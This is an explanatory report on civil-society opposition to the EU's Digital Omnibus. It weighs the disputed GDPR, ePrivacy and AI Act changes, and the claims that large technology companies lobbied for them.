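# Civil-society opposition to the EU Digital Omnibus

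## What the Digital Omnibus is and who opposes it

The Digital Omnibus is a legislative package that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 19 November 2025 to change EU laws on artificial intelligence, personal data and online privacy. One part, the AI Omnibus, amends the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since July 2026. The other, the Data Omnibus, would amend the rules on personal data, cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyberattacks, and legislators were still negotiating it in December 2026. The Commission calls the package a simplification that will save businesses money. More than a hundred digital-rights and human-rights groups, trade unions and consumer bodies call it a rollback of digital rights that serves large technology companies.

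An omnibus law changes several existing laws through a single act, so legislators debate and vote on one text instead of many. The law firm Arendt, in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, counted six laws that the two Digital Omnibus proposals would amend and four that they would repeal. Rules from three of those four would move into the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data and switching between cloud providers, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package was the Commission's seventh omnibus. By June 2026 there were ten, covering subjects including farming, chemicals and defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

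On the same day, the Commission proposed digital "business wallets" that companies could use to identify themselves to public authorities. It also opened a "digital fitness check", a wider review of the EU's digital rules. Neither is part of the two omnibus proposals, but both come up in the arguments about them.

### The laws at stake

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to use this data, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets an organisation use the data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's rights. People can ask what data an organisation holds on them and object to its use. Regulators can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

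The ePrivacy rules protect confidential communications and people's devices. A website or app generally needs a person's consent before storing information on their phone or computer or reading what is there. This rule covers cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors, and is why websites show cookie banners.

The 2024 AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans some practices and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in an area the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit, and systems built into a regulated product, such as a medical device. The duties for systems used in the sensitive areas were due to start on 2 August 2026.

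Most of the dispute is about a few changes to these laws. The Data Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it, would exempt some pseudonymised data from the GDPR for companies that cannot identify the people concerned. Pseudonymised data lack direct identifiers such as names but can be linked back to a person with further information. The proposal would also confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems, and it would move the cookie rules into the GDPR with more exceptions to consent. The AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and lightened several others.

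### The Commission's case

The European Commission's first argument is that existing reporting rules overlap. A bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to report the same incident under the GDPR, the EU's network-security directive and a separate law for the financial sector. The Data Omnibus would replace these channels with a single entry point, which the Commission expects, in *Digital Package*, to halve the reporting effort for a large majority of organisations. The Commission also argues that people face so many cookie banners that they click any button to reach the page, which it does not consider a real choice. It wanted to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

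A political programme to simplify EU rules lies behind these complaints. In 2024, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. That November, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission then set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, before the end of 2029.

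The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Another figure often cited with it, €150 billion a year, is for the business wallets and assumes that every company adopts one. The €5 billion total is hard to reconstruct. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, says "at least" instead of "up to", but the savings it lists, €1 billion a year plus a one-off €1 billion over three years, add up to €4 billion. The Commission puts the one-off savings from cloud contracts alone at around €1.5 billion. It also expects more than €800 million a year from the new cookie rules, which therefore seem to account for most of the recurring savings. All of these are initial estimates of what businesses would save, and they do not include any loss or gain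 in protection for the people whose data are involved.

The Commission says that standards for citizens and their personal data "will be fully upheld", and it presents the most disputed GDPR changes as codifying what courts and regulators have already accepted. RTÉ's *EU Commission proposes simplification of digital rules* reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, told reporters that legitimate interest was already in the GDPR and that European data protection authorities had already accepted its use for AI under certain conditions. The Commission also points to benefits for users, who could refuse all cookies with one click. Websites would have to respect that choice for six months, and a company that broke the device rules would face the GDPR's fines.

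The Commission and its critics disagree about whether the Digital Omnibus is a simplification or a rollback. A simplification lowers the cost of complying with a rule while keeping the protection the same. A rollback removes or weakens a protection, a right or the means to enforce it. One package can contain both, and either can save businesses money.

### From proposal to law

The Commission drafts EU laws, but Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, decide on them with equal powers. In Parliament, committees amend the draft, and the full chamber, called the plenary, can vote on the result. The committees on industry and on civil liberties share the work on the Data Omnibus. In the Council, national officials work through the text until enough governments agree. Each institution takes its resulting text, called its negotiating position, into a trilogue,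 a closed negotiation with the other institution and the Commission that settles the final wording. Parliament and the Council must then formally adopt the outcome. The AI Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication. Legislators hurried because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started in August. They struck a deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm Shumaker.

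The EU published the AI Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council of the EU announced its position on the Data Omnibus on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament's internal talks on it have paused over divisions in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv.

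### The open letter of November 2025

Opposition began before the Commission published the Digital Omnibus. In November 2025, a coalition working from leaked drafts wrote to the Commission to demand that it stop. EDRi (European Digital Rights, a network of about 50 organisations, academics and campaigners) and Amnesty International published the open letter, *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*.

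Its signatories accuse the Commission of trying to dismantle protections covertly, under the label of "technical streamlining" and through rushed procedures that escape democratic oversight. They say weaker ePrivacy rules would make it easier to track people through their phones, cars and homes, and cite a press investigation which found that commercially traded location data had exposed the home addresses of EU officials and people's visits to clinics and places of worship. They argue that changes to the GDPR would let companies "mark their own homework". Under the changes to the AI Act, they say, providers of AI tools could secretly exempt themselves from its obligations, and penalties for selling dangerous systems would be delayed. They also object on environmental grounds that the package would help companies train AI systems which consume large amounts of energy and water for benefits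 nobody has clearly shown.

They also see the package as part of a series. They say earlier omnibuses had already endangered social and environmental protections in the name of simplification. They argue that if compliance is the real difficulty, the Commission should leave the laws alone and give companies and authorities better guidance and tools.

The signatories' most widely repeated warning was that the Digital Omnibus "would be the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were judging drafts, and they offer no comparison with earlier EU measures to support the claim. On AI registration, they feared a secret exemption "from all obligations", whereas the Commission describes a lighter registration burden for systems used in sensitive areas for tasks that are not high-risk. EDRi still objected after the proposal was published, and responded on 19 November with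 a press release titled *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections*.

The coalition demanded that the Commission immediately halt any reopening of the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules, the AI Act and other core digital laws. It also wanted the Commission to recommit itself to rights-based regulation, enforce existing rules, and restore proper consultation, with a real role for civil society and affected communities. Better-drafted amendments would not have met the first demand. Once the Commission went ahead, only Parliament and the Council could meet it, by rejecting the proposals or stripping them down.

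### Who signed

The version Amnesty published had 127 signatories, and EDRi's final version had 133. The late additions included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the best-known digital-rights group in the United States, and the CyberPeace Institute. EDRi's announcement, *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return*, lists 133 signatories at the top but "126" fellow signatories at the end.

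Digital-rights groups form the core of the opposition. They include EDRi, the international group Access Now, and noyb, a Vienna organisation known for its legal complaints under the GDPR. There are also national groups, such as the Chaos Computer Club in Germany and Bits of Freedom in the Netherlands. Some of these groups belong to EDRi, so the count of 133 includes both the EDRi network and several of its members.

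The other signatories are more varied than the subject would suggest. They include human-rights organisations such as Amnesty International and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and groups that represent people with a particular stake in automated decisions, such as the European Disability Forum and the European Network Against Racism. Trade unions signed, including the Austrian Trade Union Federation and the European Public Service Union. So did environmental organisations such as the European Environmental Bureau and Friends of the Earth Ireland, probably as much because of the earlier omnibuses as because of this one. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, also signed, as did two national consumer bodies, the Norwegian Consumer Council and Spain's CECU.

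A less expected opponent is the German professional association of data protection officers, whose members do the compliance work that the Commission wants to make cheaper. The opposition therefore includes people who apply the rules in practice as well as campaigners.

The coalition has since widened. Its statement on the anniversary of the proposal, published by the French human-rights league LDH as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), was also issued on behalf of academics, researchers and companies.

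### BEUC's separate position

BEUC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's national consumer groups, is not on the list. It wrote separately to McGrath and to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, on 12 November 2025, also in response to reports about the drafts. BEUC (2025) makes many of the same arguments as the coalition. It objects to narrowing the definition of personal data, to using legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and for access to people's devices, and to delaying the AI Act.

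BEUC's letter criticises the Commission for failing to meet its own standards, rather than alleging a covert plan. It complains that changes which "go beyond a targeted revision" came without the impact assessment that the EU's principles for good lawmaking call for. It adds that the Commission consulted no one about these changes, although the call for evidence that ran from mid-September to mid-October 2025 was an obvious opportunity to do so. The Irish government had also urged the Commission, before the Omnibus was published, to base simplification on evidence, including impact assessments, RTÉ reported.

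BEUC also disputes the economic argument for the package. It argues that loosening the rules on cookies and AI training would mostly benefit data brokers and AI developers outside Europe, and would remove requirements meant to give European companies a level playing field. If BEUC is right, the package fails the Commission's own test of competitiveness, regardless of its effects on privacy.

BEUC became more critical after the proposal was published. In the press release *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025), its director general, Agustín Reyna, said that the text "can only be read as deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". But BEUC did not ask for the laws to be left as they were. Reyna wanted legislators to make compliance easier for both companies and consumers, and BEUC welcomed the digital fitness check, which EDRi had described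 a few days earlier as a roadmap for still more deregulation.

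## Whether the changes take rights away

In practice, a change is a rollback rather than a simplification if people can no longer demand, learn or contest what they could before. This test is hard to apply because the baseline could be the wording of the law, the EU Court of Justice's interpretation of it, or regulators' enforcement of it, and in data protection these have not always matched.

In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study commissioned by Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO), Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) similarly separate measures that mainly remove duplication, such as joint incident reporting, from those that alter how core safeguards work. The second group includes changes to the scope of the GDPR, access to one's own data and the legal grounds for AI. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”* presented this as proof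 of the critics' case. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė are more careful, calling the package contested, giving both sides on each provision, and describing their conclusions as a starting point based on early reactions. Their study establishes that some changes are substantive, but such changes do not necessarily leave people worse off.

The groups called the Commission's original text a "rollback", so their claim should be tested against that text. Parliament and the Council have since changed parts of it.

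### What counts as personal data

Under one of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation holding the data or by somebody else. The Commission kept the law's definition of personal data and proposed adding three sentences:

- Information is not personal data for every holder merely because one of them can identify the person.
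- It is not personal data for a holder that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.
- It does not become personal data for that holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

A separate article would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain holders.

Suppose an advertising firm holds a profile, filed under a code, showing that the owner of a particular phone reads about fertility treatment and lives in a certain district. An online shop has the list that links the codes to customers' names, and the advertising firm cannot get it. Regulators have traditionally treated such a profile as personal data in both companies' hands, so the woman it describes can ask the advertising firm for a copy and object to its use. Under the proposal, the firm could reply that the profile is not personal data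 in its hands and that it does not have to comply. The third sentence of the proposed text would let it give the same reply even if it sold the profile to the shop, which can identify her. The shop would still have to answer her, but she would first need to find out that it had bought the profile, and the advertising firm would have no GDPR duty to tell her.

EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026) describes a circular situation in which people would have to prove that the GDPR applies without seeing the data they need to prove it. BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) makes the same objection and warns that cookies, device codes and scrambled email addresses could fall outside the law.

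The advertising firm might not win. The existing definition lists an "online identifier" among the things that can identify a person, and the Commission did not change that wording. A regulator could decide that a firm able to pick out one phone and send it advertisements has identified the owner, even without a name. BEUC also overstates the change when it says that the GDPR would no longer cover anything that does not immediately identify a person. The GDPR would still cover data if the holder could reasonably work out who the person was. Still, the firm would gain a defence, and the woman would have to defeat it before she could use any of her rights.

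Both sides rely on a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice about pseudonymised data that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had passed to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court rejected the argument that such data are personal data in all cases and for everyone. The title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, matches the Commission's reading. The lawyer Ulrich Baumgartner goes further in *EU Digital Omnibus*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He traces the relative approach to a 2016 ruling and says that supervisory authorities largely ignored it for years. In his view, the first two sentences only restate existing law.

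Baumgartner does not say the same of the third sentence. The Court had held that data become personal data for the sender too if it shares them with someone who can identify the person. According to Baumgartner, a Commission representative confirmed that the third sentence was aimed at "overruling" this. Baumgartner defends the sentence on practical grounds. The Data Act obliges some companies to share technical data on request, and they can rarely tell whether each recipient could link the data to a person. A company therefore risks a GDPR penalty if it shares the data and may breach the Data Act if it refuses.

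EDRi replies that the SRB judgment depended on strict limits on who could see the data, and that the Commission turned a ruling on particular facts into a general exemption. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also think the proposal goes too far. They adopted a joint opinion in February 2026, and in the press release *Digital Omnibus* (2026) they urged legislators not to adopt the new definition, saying that it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and "clearly go beyond" the Court's case law. The EDPS is not neutral on that case law, because the Court rejected its argument in the SRB case. The first two sentences are closer to a dispute about what the law already was, but the third is a rollback, and even a defender of the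 reform accepts that the Commission wanted it to depart from the Court.

The groups and the authorities also object to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR. The Commission would do this through implementing acts, and BEUC points out that Parliament cannot block these afterwards. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the power is a useful check because the EDPB would otherwise define the limits of its own jurisdiction. That worry about regulators is reasonable, but it does not explain why the Commission should settle the scope of a fundamental right without a vote in Parliament.

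### Training AI on personal data

Companies can already rely on legitimate interest to train AI in some cases, as the EDPB accepted in December 2024. They must show that they need the data, and their interest must pass the usual balancing test against people's rights. The Commission proposed a new article, 88c, stating that developing and running AI may be a legitimate interest.

EDRi fears that regulators and courts would read a dedicated article as a presumption in favour of AI companies, even though the balancing test would formally remain. BEUC complains that the article sets no limit on the amount or type of data, which could include social media posts and private messages. It recommends barring companies from using legitimate interest for AI at all. That would make the law stricter than it is now, so the Commission does not take away an existing right by leaving it out.

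In return, the Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to the processing of personal data for AI, and stronger duties to inform people. Under the ordinary rule, a company can refuse a person's objection if it has compelling grounds to continue processing their data. Barczentewicz describes the proposed right as stronger than the existing one. EDRi argues that companies could refuse objections on the grounds that honouring them would undermine the whole system, but that argument fits the ordinary right better than an unconditional one.

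The more serious difficulty is that people cannot object to training they do not know about. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė report noyb's complaint that users would have to opt out thousands of times a year to keep their data from every company that collects it online. This is a good argument for requiring consent but weaker evidence of a rollback, because people already face the same difficulty when companies rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB and EDPS considered the new article unnecessary, but listed it among the changes that need fine-tuning rather than those that raise significant concerns.

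The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or political opinions, with limited exceptions. The Commission proposed another exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep them out of the system's output.

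BEUC warns that such systems could then influence insurance prices and credit decisions. Other critics cited by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė expect developers to keep sensitive data by default, because they can nearly always claim that cleaning a huge dataset is too difficult. Barczentewicz answers that anyone who trains AI on large parts of the web will collect some sensitive data by accident. If he is right, these developers cannot fully obey the strict ban, and the exception would replace it with duties they could meet. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the exception's aim but asked for a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the system's life.

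By this test, people would lose some legal protection under the exception. Someone whose medical history is in a training set can currently argue that the developer has no right to keep it there. With the exception, the developer could answer that removing it would be disproportionate. The loss may be small in practice if regulators were never going to enforce a complete ban.

### Asking to see one's own data

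The Court of Justice has ruled that an organisation must honour a person's right to see their own data whatever their motive, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, explains. The organisation can refuse a request or charge a fee only if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission proposed also allowing organisations to refuse or charge when a person abuses the right by using it for purposes other than protecting their data. According to Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus*, organisations could also treat overly broad requests as excessive.

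Workers in particular have used the right to access their personal data. In one case, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to hand over specified data and explain certain automated decisions.

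The European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's text to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, including those against Uber and Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, concluded that similar victories could become more difficult. An employer could refuse a worker's request for data by saying the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The worker might then need a lawyer just to obtain records the employer already has.

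This is a legal thought experiment by an institute that has taken a side in the dispute, and Ponce Del Castillo had opposed the Omnibus in print before the study appeared. It cannot predict how courts would rule. The Uber drivers won under a rule that made their motive irrelevant, while under the proposal they would first have had to successfully defend that motive. They could have argued that finding out how a company uses one's data to make decisions is what data protection is for.

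The study also covers four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and for three of the drivers the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement. The Commission's text would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which Turki says would have given Uber a stronger defence. Uber might still have lost because it had not heard the drivers' side. BEUC notes that the safeguards for contesting an automated decision would remain, including the chance for people to give their side.

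BEUC gives the example of a consumer who needs to see her credit profile because it wrongly lists a loan. The example is weak because the GDPR gives her the right to correct inaccurate data, so a lender would struggle to call her purpose unrelated. The risk is greater for researchers, because some studies of political polarisation and online harm rely on volunteers who request their data from a platform and donate it. These requests are plainly for research, so the platform could refuse them or charge for each one.

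Industry groups and several national authorities reply that people misuse the right to gather evidence for unrelated claims, such as disputes over rent, and that answering requests costs too much. Small publishers complain that they face the same procedures as large technology companies. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė found a lack of evidence about how common the problem is or what it costs. They also report the practical objection that an organisation would have to guess at people's motives. Anyone who knew the rule could write that their purpose was data protection, so the restriction would mostly catch people who were honest or badly advised.

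The EDPB and EDPS support clearer rules against abuse but say that making a request for a purpose other than data protection should not count as a sign of abuse. Their version would deal with vexatious requests without affecting the Uber drivers' rights. The Commission's version takes away a right that the Court had confirmed and is the clearest rollback in the Data Omnibus.

### The AI Act's register and delayed duties

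Under the 2024 AI Act, a provider can decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then record its reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

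The open letter of November 2025 warned of a secret exemption. Providers could already exempt themselves under the 2024 Act, but they had to record the exemption in a public entry, and the proposal would have removed that requirement. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications and decides that the software is exempt because it only does clerical work. A public entry lets a journalist or a trade union find the software and challenge that judgment. If the entry were no longer required, they might never learn of the company's decision, and the authorities would have to know which provider to ask. *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* (Naranjo and Day, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberties, compares the change to letting food companies stop listing ingredients. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted to keep the requirement, according to the National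 Law Review. The proposal was a narrow rollback, because it would have removed information from public view to save providers some paperwork. Legislators later kept most of the requirement.

The delay to the high-risk duties affects many more people. The Commission wanted the duties to start only when standards and guidance were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for systems used in sensitive areas. The final law made that the fixed start date, 16 months after the original date of 2 August 2026.

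Once the duties apply, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, must manage the risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible. An employer using the tool must tell applicants that it plays a part in the decision. If the tool ranks 5,000 people a month, it will rank 80,000 during the delay without those protections. They keep their rights under the GDPR and equality law, but some will not know that they have anything to contest.

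A transitional rule in Article 111 of the AI Act could make the gap last much longer for some tools. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, and delaying the duties also delays this cut-off. A hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old timetable, but under the new one it can stay outside the duties after December 2027 until its design changes significantly. Makers of older products therefore have a reason to keep their updates small. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

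The delay is best described as a temporary rollback of protections that the EU had already promised, with a lasting exemption for some of the systems that reach the market in the meantime. Supporters can say that it takes nothing away, since the duties had not yet begun. They also have a practical case, because the technical standards were late and several of the experts whom Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė interviewed thought companies needed more time. But Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė add that the standards should be voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways.

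### The change that campaigners want to keep

The Commission also proposed letting people set their privacy choices once in their browser, which would automatically send those choices to every website. Sites would have to respect them instead of asking each visitor again. By this test, the change is a gain, because a person could refuse tracking everywhere with far less effort, and websites would need fewer banners.

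BEUC supports the idea with reservations. It worries that consent to one use of data could automatically extend to similar uses, and that technical standards bodies would decide questions of fundamental rights. It also sees no justification for letting media companies ignore a refusal. The EDPB and EDPS strongly support the aim of reducing cookie banners.

Nineteen digital-rights groups behind a campaign called "Kill the cookie banner" wrote to the EU institutions in September 2026, asking them to adopt the measure. They consider it the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. They point to California, where websites already respect a standard refusal signal called Global Privacy Control. Advertising technology companies and publishers resisted the measure because they fear that fewer people would consent to tracking.

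The campaign's supporters include noyb, which had also signed the November 2025 letter demanding that the Commission halt any reopening of the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules. Ten months later, it was asking legislators not to abandon part of the resulting package. That position is sensible but hard to reconcile with calling the whole package a rollback. By March 2026, EDRi had also moved beyond the slogan, ranking the GDPR changes by how much harm they would do and accepting that a few could work as targeted amendments if legislators tightened them. Berjon, writing from a digital-business perspective in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, similarly concludes that a few of the data provisions achieve real simplification but more would work against the Commission's own aims.

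The provisions also affect one another, so legislators cannot judge each one separately. The new consent rule for devices would apply only to personal data. BEUC warns that if the codes stored in cookies no longer counted as personal data, the rule might hardly apply to cookies.

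## Whether the package serves large technology companies

The groups' other main claim is that the Digital Omnibus is the work of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. This could mean that the text matches what the companies asked for, that their lobbying caused it, that they gain most from it, or that the Commission shut other people out while preparing it. These claims need different evidence, because a company can ask for a change the Commission wanted anyway or gain from one it never requested.

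### What the companies asked for

The main evidence that the package matches companies' requests comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The two organisations, both signatories of the November letter, compared the Commission's wording of eight proposed changes with requests from companies and trade associations. They found these requests in replies to the Commission's public call for evidence, in letters to governments and in the German parliament's lobby register. According to The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigns for fairer access to policymakers, seven of the eight changes closely match the industry's positions. The exception appears to be the change on automated decisions, where the two organisations think insurers' lobbying was decisive.

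One of the closest matches between industry requests and the package concerns the public register of AI systems. Dot Europe, an association whose members include large technology companies, asked the Commission to drop registration for providers that can justify why their system poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed deleting the paragraph of the AI Act that requires this registration. DigitalEurope, another trade association, had wanted to abolish all mandatory registration and the databases, but did not succeed.

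The package matches company lobbying less closely on people's right to see their own data. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to support letting organisations refuse requests that would take "disproportionate effort", considering the cost. The Commission's text instead made refusal depend on the person's purpose. If a driver wanted his trip records for a dismissal case and the company could export them in a minute, Google's wording would not let the company refuse, but the Commission's might. Both proposals weaken the same right, but the Commission's is closer to Ola's argument in court that its drivers' requests were an abuse of data protection rights.

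DigitalEurope (2026) rejects the label of a Big Tech lobby. It says that large technology companies are a small part of its membership, which includes 43 national associations and 120 companies in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and energy. It adds that every member has one vote, and that its proposals on personal data clarify existing concepts and remove no core safeguards. The objection is fair but barely weakens the comparison. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote DigitalEurope on four of the eight changes, and for three of those they also quote Meta or an association that represents the largest companies. They rely mainly on DigitalEurope only for the definition of personal data, where they add that Microsoft's German branch lobbied along similar lines.

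A bigger limitation is that the two organisations chose the eight changes themselves and did not count how many of the industry's requests the Commission turned down. Meta, for example, wanted a pause in the implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act, while the Commission proposed delaying parts of it. The eight changes also leave out the browser setting for cookie choices, which Google opposes. The analysis shows that large companies got much of what they wanted on several disputed points, but "seven of eight" is not their success rate across the whole package.

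The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited eight companies and associations to respond. Its page *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* records no response from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Dot Europe or the Information Technology Industry Council, and says that CCIA, an association whose members include Google and Meta, declined to comment. Besides DigitalEurope, only the insurers' association answered. Insurance Europe (2026) said it had asked for clarity about when companies may use automated decisions, and that customers would keep the right to contest a decision or have a human step in.

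### Whether their lobbying caused the changes

Large technology companies had the money to influence the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* (Eydlin, 2026) reports that companies and associations from all sectors spent €382 million in 2025, with technology and finance spending the most. Technology companies also had opportunities to influence the Commission in September 2025, when its digital department held five workshops on the Digital Omnibus, called "reality checks", to hear how existing rules work in practice.

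Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the workshops' attendance lists on 16 October 2025. The Commission extended its deadline to 27 November, eight days after it was due to publish the proposal. Vranken complained that the request was far too small to justify an extension, and the Commission then sent him a reply.

The evidence about members of Parliament has less to do with the Commission's text. Meta met members of three groups to the right of the EPP, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe as far-right, 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026. It had met a far-right member only once in the whole previous term. Four of the 38 meetings took place in the week of 8 December 2025, and the Digital Omnibus came up in most of those four. Google joined a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six members from France's Rassemblement National a few days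 after the Commission published the package on 19 November 2025. Because meetings held after publication could not have shaped the proposal, they are better evidence of how the companies hoped to get it through Parliament.

The US government has also pressed the EU. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, describes the Trump administration as threatening sanctions and retaliation where European digital rules could hurt American companies' revenue. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that the administration backed a year-long industry campaign to delay the AI Act. US pressure is therefore a plausible reason for the delay, but the late technical standards are a simpler one.

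European governments and companies wanted lighter rules too. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, before the Trump administration took office. The German government pushed for the limit on access requests. BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), a press release from the main European employers' confederation, said the package met long-standing demands from European business owners and was "not about yielding to external pressure". BusinessEurope has an interest in saying so, but its members have complained about EU paperwork for years.

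Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that some of these demands originally came from Big Tech, citing Google's paper to the German government. Duffy's follow-up research, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (October 2026), describes a massive Big Tech campaign supported by Germany and Ireland. A government may hold a view because a company persuaded it or because it already agreed, and similar wording doesn't show which. A draft that changed after a particular meeting, or an official's account of why it changed, would be stronger evidence, but the January analysis contains neither. The analysis makes it likely that lobbying influenced several provisions, but doesn't prove that any of them would have been different without it.

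### Google and the cookie reform

The inclusion of Article 88b, the browser setting for cookie choices, suggests that large technology companies did not dictate the proposal. *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026) quotes a submission in which Google told the Commission that the article "should be deleted".

In a paper in the German lobby register, Google predicts that browser-level choices would cut consent rates by 60% to 65% and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in revenue from digital advertising. Its model draws on Apple's experience with iPhone apps, which since 2021 have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. About 78% of users refuse. Google argues that people say no by default when they must decide about every website at once, whereas around 70% agree when a site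 they know asks them.

noyb replies that only about 3% to 10% of people want tracking, and that websites get far higher consent rates through tricks such as hidden "no" buttons. So both sides expect a simple, central question to produce many refusals. Google treats these as a loss of context and noyb treats them as people's real preference. noyb also points out that the Commission's text would still allow consent for individual sites, which undermines Google's picture of a single yes or no for the whole web.

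noyb is less convincing when it says that the reform would not affect media companies at all because they are exempt. Google gives the example of a newspaper that shows a reader an advertisement for running shoes because she earlier visited a running club's site. The club's site has no exemption, so if she refuses tracking there, the newspaper has less information with which to sell the advertisement.

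On 18 June 2026, a Council draft dropped Article 88b. According to noyb, Germany, France and Poland had asked for this, "presumably" after heavy pressure from the tracking industry. Tech Policy Press's *Digital Omnibus proposal could finally end Europe's cookie banner problem* says that governments feared struggling news companies would lose more advertising income, and that Google had stoked this fear.

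Like Google, many European organisations opposed centralised consent. Fifteen industry groups had written against it, according to MLex's *Consent provision in EU 'digital omnibus' raises concerns, industry groups say*. Polish business chambers, including Lewiatan (2026), asked in a joint position for the article to be deleted. Creatives Unite's *Publishers Warn Brussels Cookie Reforms Hand The Keys to Google And Apple* reports that seven media associations also wanted it deleted, but for nearly the opposite reason to Google's. They feared that the makers of the Chrome and Safari browsers would come between publishers and their readers.

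The episode is evidence against the idea that Google wrote the Commission's proposal. It also shows that the companies did not need to write it, because governments can remove an unwelcome article later. Lobbying probably helped remove this one, and IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* credits intense pressure from media and advertising groups. It is harder to tell how much Google contributed, since a German or Polish minister would have heard the same request from domestic publishers and businesses.

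### Who would gain most

BEUC expects companies outside Europe to gain most from looser data rules. Their advantage would come partly from the data they already have. A clearer right to train AI on personal data is worth more to Meta, which holds years of its users' posts, than to a start-up with no users yet. Legal resources also matter. The German consumer federation vzbv argues that large companies can more easily use exceptions and vague definitions, while smaller European providers face legal uncertainty and extra compliance work.

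A group representing smaller technology companies shares the worry. The European Digital SME Alliance warned the Commission not to create "new advantages for foreign tech incumbents", according to the Jacques Delors Centre. The think tank also calls this a real risk, but it does not estimate how large and small companies would share the gains.

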